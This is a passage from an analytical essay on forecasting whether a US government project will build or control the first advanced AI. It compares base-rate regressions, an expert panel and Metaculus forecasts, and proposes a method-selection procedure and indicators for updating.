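Each of these classes is defensible, yet their base rates range from 23% to 78%. The rules for inclusion also affect the rate. The organizers excluded innovations that came partly or wholly from abroad, which removed the automobile and the Human Genome Project. For past AI, they included only models with more than 1,000 citations, which favors openly published work and would miss a secret government system.

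To combine the classes, they used a linear regression:

probability = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

Each x is 1 if a technology belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the estimated effect of belonging. AIR-10 belongs to all five. With every class treated as equally informative, the regression gives a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. A megaproject would cost roughly $30 billion in today's economy, and hardly any past AI breakthrough can have cost that much, so the model has to extrapolate by adding together effects estimated from different technologies.

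*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* shows how much the estimate depends on the list of cases. It used an earlier, unpublished list compiled by Anderson-Samways, and counted a technology as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions. The government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28%. The fractions come from shared projects, such as the digital computer, which counts as one-third. The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% at other times. It was 38% for very expensive technologies and 24% for cheaper ones. Both gaps are smaller than one standard error, so they could easily be due to chance.

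Many officials seem to rely on a single case, the Manhattan Project, as their reference class for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project in 2024 and the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Gibbons criticizes several parts of the nuclear comparison. A forecaster who agrees with the criticism still has to take the officials' language into account, because an analogy can influence what a government does even if it is a bad one.

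### Comparing the answers

| Source | Forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on past technologies | 59% | 21–88% |
| Five policy experts | 40% | |
| Whole panel | 34% | 11–61% |
| Six professional forecasters | 28% | |
| Metaculus, different question | 13% | |

The regression and the panel disagree less than their central estimates suggest, since each estimate falls within the other's interval. They also aren't independent, because eight of the 11 panelists wrote that the data on past technologies had led them to raise their forecasts. The gap between experts and forecasters is weak evidence of a real difference. If one of the five experts had answered 30 points lower, the experts' average would have fallen by six points, half the gap.

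Anderson-Samways and Delaney took the 13% figure from Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), where the forecast stood at 15% in July 2025. That question isn't limited to the US government or to systems built by 2035, and it doesn't assume that an American developer comes first. Including other governments should raise the probability, but the other differences could raise or lower it, so nobody can tell how far the Metaculus crowd and the panel disagree. The crowd's forecasts for the six types of group also added up to 106%, which is more than is possible if only one type can come first.

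Other Metaculus questions show how much the wording matters. In late October 2026, forecasters gave an 11% chance that a government project will be responsible for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project" to build it was February 2028. These forecasts are compatible if the crowd expects the project to start but not to produce the first AGI. In June, forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government will control any US AI company or project before 2029. An official who asked for "the probability of a government AI project" could get an answer based on any of these questions.

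For the workshop's own question, the panel's 34% is the best starting point. The regression uses no information about the present, including that private companies lead the field and have far more computing power than government labs. Its 59% is still a good reason not to treat the panel's figure as an upper limit.

### Why the discussion moved so few people

The panelists' first forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9). Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that neither the data nor the discussion changed the panelists' minds much.

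R² alone can't support that conclusion, because it measures whether the people who started high also finished high. If all 11 had raised their forecasts by exactly 15 points, R² would still have been 1. Better evidence is that the individual changes were fairly small on average and that the intervals stayed wide, with an average width of 48.9 points at the start and 50.1 at the end.

The averages don't show some of the changes in individual forecasts. The two most skeptical panelists' intervals widened from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%, so the workshop made them less sure. Forecasts from before and after the panel saw the data had a correlation of 0.96, and those from before and after the discussion had a correlation of 0.86, so the discussion changed the panelists' relative positions slightly more than the data did.

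Most plausibly, the panelists disagreed about things no one could settle in an afternoon, such as how soon AIR-10 will arrive and how a future president will see China. Discussion can still be useful. On a separate question about whether the military or intelligence agencies would control a government project, several people had missed that they were supposed to assume the project existed, and they later corrected their answers. The lack of change in the forecasts also doesn't show whether they are accurate, since people have no reason to change their answers if they already share the relevant facts or are all wrong in the same way.

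The order of events may also have mattered, because panelists who have already written down 20% may be reluctant to raise their estimate to 50% when they see the base rates.

### A procedure for choosing

The procedure below is inferred from the evidence on wars, crises and bargaining, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Its first step agrees with Armstrong, who found that quantitative methods beat judgment when there is enough data. When there isn't, he bases the choice of method on whether large changes are likely and whether the decision-makers are in conflict.

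1. **Count the comparable cases.** With a hundred or more, build a statistical model or a detailed base rate. With ten to a hundred, use a simple base rate and adjust it by hand. With fewer than ten, use structured analogies. These cutoffs are rough, but the uncertainty behind them is real. If 3 of 10 past cases ended in a yes, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 7% to 65%, while 30 of 100 gives about 21% to 40%.
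2. **List the deciders.** If one leader decides, recruit people who know that leader and the powers of the office. If two or three sides are in open conflict, consider a role-play. If a dozen parties have known positions, use a weighted mean. For hundreds of legislators, start with the record of similar bills.
3. **Check whether the options are known.** Role-plays, analogies and bargaining scales all need a list or range of outcomes, and they will miss a decision that isn't on it. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, argue that the traditional idea of nationalization, in which the state takes ownership, is not the government's only option. Ask several experts to write down possible actions separately, and keep a probability for "something else".
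4. **Set the horizon.** If the question will resolve within about a year, a forecasting crowd or an AI forecasting system can answer it and soon receive a score. If it will take more than about three years, use a panel and write shorter questions to go with it.
5. **Pick a main method and a check.** The check should be able to fail for a different reason. A panel and a language model that have read the same news are a poor pair. A panel and a base rate are a better one, provided the panel answers first. Decide in advance how to weight the two and how large a gap between them should prompt a second look.

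For the workshop's question, these steps lead to roughly the method the organizers used. They had 35 loosely comparable cases, and the question involved many decision-makers over a decade, a list of routes and a distant deadline, so they used a panel and compared its forecasts with base rates. They did not write short-term questions that could show whether the forecast was on track.

### The five kinds of reaction

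| Reaction | Main method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Law by a date | Base rate from similar bills, adjusted by hand | Forecasting crowd or AI system |
| Executive order | Forecasting crowd or AI system, updated often | Rate of past orders on the subject |
| Bargaining over content | Weighted mean of the parties' positions | Role-play |
| Military or covert action | Small panel that starts from the nuclear record | Role-play of a crisis |
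| Long-run change in the state's role | Panel with several reference classes | Short-term indicators |

Forecasting whether a law will pass depends mostly on finding the right past bills to compare it with. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that the US would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. That is about 42% a year if the chance is spread evenly over three and a half years. This looks far too high compared with the record of separate AI bills, but Congress could also put such a requirement in the large defense bill that it passes nearly every year. An analyst should count how often AI clauses have survived in that bill before accepting or rejecting the 85%.

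Predicting executive orders requires a method that forecasters can update within days, because a president can sign or drop an order without warning. The rate at which presidents have signed similar orders in the past is a useful check when a crowd of forecasters overreacts to a leaked draft.

A forecast of a deal's terms matters only if there is a deal, and in June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave just a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. When only two parties are bargaining, a weighted mean of their positions does little more than pick a point between them. Role-play should be the main method in that case, since Armstrong found it most effective when two parties in conflict are responding to large changes.

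To forecast an attack on an AI project, the panel must first estimate the chance of a crisis, then use role-plays to estimate the chance that a crisis would lead to an attack. If the chance of a crisis is 10%, and 30% of the role-plays end in an attack, the combined forecast is 3%. The 30% is less reliable than the 10% if the players know little about the real leaders.

Besides several reference classes, a panel on a long-run change needs questions that resolve while officials can still act on the answers.

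### Breaking a distant question into indicators

Organizers of the large US forecasting tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to close that gap. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started with three scenarios for 2025:

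- US–China tensions rise and the AI industry booms.
- Tensions rise and the industry declines.
- Tensions fall and the industry booms.

They left out the fourth combination after experts called it unlikely.

The team broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions with China, and chose measurable indicators for each predictor. For tensions, they used trade, visas for Chinese workers, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast on CSET's platform, Foretell. The researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with a projection from past data:

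trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% interval

For US–China trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that difference by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 in the direction of higher tension. The other three indicators scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average of all four, weighted equally, is 0.6. If trade had half the weight and the airspace flights a tenth, the average would be 0.8.

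Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, but their own numbers can support a different answer. The largest departure by far was 5.2, for remote software jobs during the pandemic, and growth in remote work was a predictor of the scenario with falling tensions. A simple average of the published predictor scores, with the sign reversed wherever a scenario called for a decrease, would rank that scenario first. The researchers sensibly avoided calculating scenario scores because they thought that would magnify errors, so their ranking came from their judgment about which indicators mattered.

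An index of this kind also gives no probability for the scenario. An analyst can get one by asking experts how likely each indicator is if the scenario comes true and if it doesn't. Suppose the indicator for the workshop's question is whether Congress funds a government project to train advanced AI by 2028. The experts give this a 40% chance in a future where a government project wins the race and 10% in one where it doesn't. Starting from 34%, a yes would raise the probability of a government win to 67%:

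0.34 × 0.4 ÷ (0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.1) = 0.67

A "no" would lower the forecast to 26%. The indicator is worth following because either answer would change the forecast, and forecasters will know the answer years before 2035.

Page (2021) later applied the approach to relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*. The crowd made forecasts, and so did the people directly involved, whose forecasts showed where they disagreed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* reports that 56% of the people directly involved expected relations to improve over five years. They also expected the department's contracts with the five largest technology companies to rise well above trend. They disagreed much more about how many Carnegie Mellon computer science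 graduates would join companies that work with the department.

Contracts are easy to count, but they are an imperfect measure of a government's relationship with AI companies. In 2026 the Pentagon signed a new contract with OpenAI while the government was fighting Anthropic in court. An analyst who followed only the total value of contracts would have missed the dispute with Anthropic.

### Signs that a method is failing

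A forecast can go stale without anyone noticing. On Metaculus, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) showed an 11% chance in October 2025 that a government project would be responsible for the first artificial general intelligence. The forecast was still 11% a year later, after the US government had begun to intervene in model releases, and the number of forecasters had risen only from 94 to 97. The forecasters may have considered the news and decided that it made no difference, but many of them may not have returned to the question. An analyst should therefore check how many people have updated their forecasts recently. Some questions also have very few forecasters, such as one about whether the government would nationalize particular AI companies, which had three in June 2026.

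The reasons behind a forecast can also become outdated. Three workshop panelists argued that the political climate didn't support nationalization. By June 2026, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was arguing against government control as a current proposal, and in October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued for it. Two opinion pieces don't show that Congress would agree, but OpenAI was also discussing a government stake with the administration.

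Another of the panel's reasons has become stronger. Four panelists thought that if AIR-10 came within a few years, the government would be too slow to build it first. Between June and late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The two changes push the forecast in opposite directions, so 34% could still be about right, but a new panel should redo the forecast. Readers can check the forecast this way only because the organizers recorded the panel's reasons along with the numbers.

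Some conditional questions are never scored because their condition isn't met. One on Metaculus asked when AI would be able to develop AI software if the US restricted computing power before 2026. The US did not, so Metaculus annulled that half of the question. If this keeps happening, the analyst should choose conditions that are more likely to be met.

The most urgent sign is a government action that was missing from the list of options. The experts who wrote the list may have overlooked other actions for the same reason, so adding the new action and keeping the old probabilities isn't enough. The analyst should go back to the third step of the procedure and ask different people.
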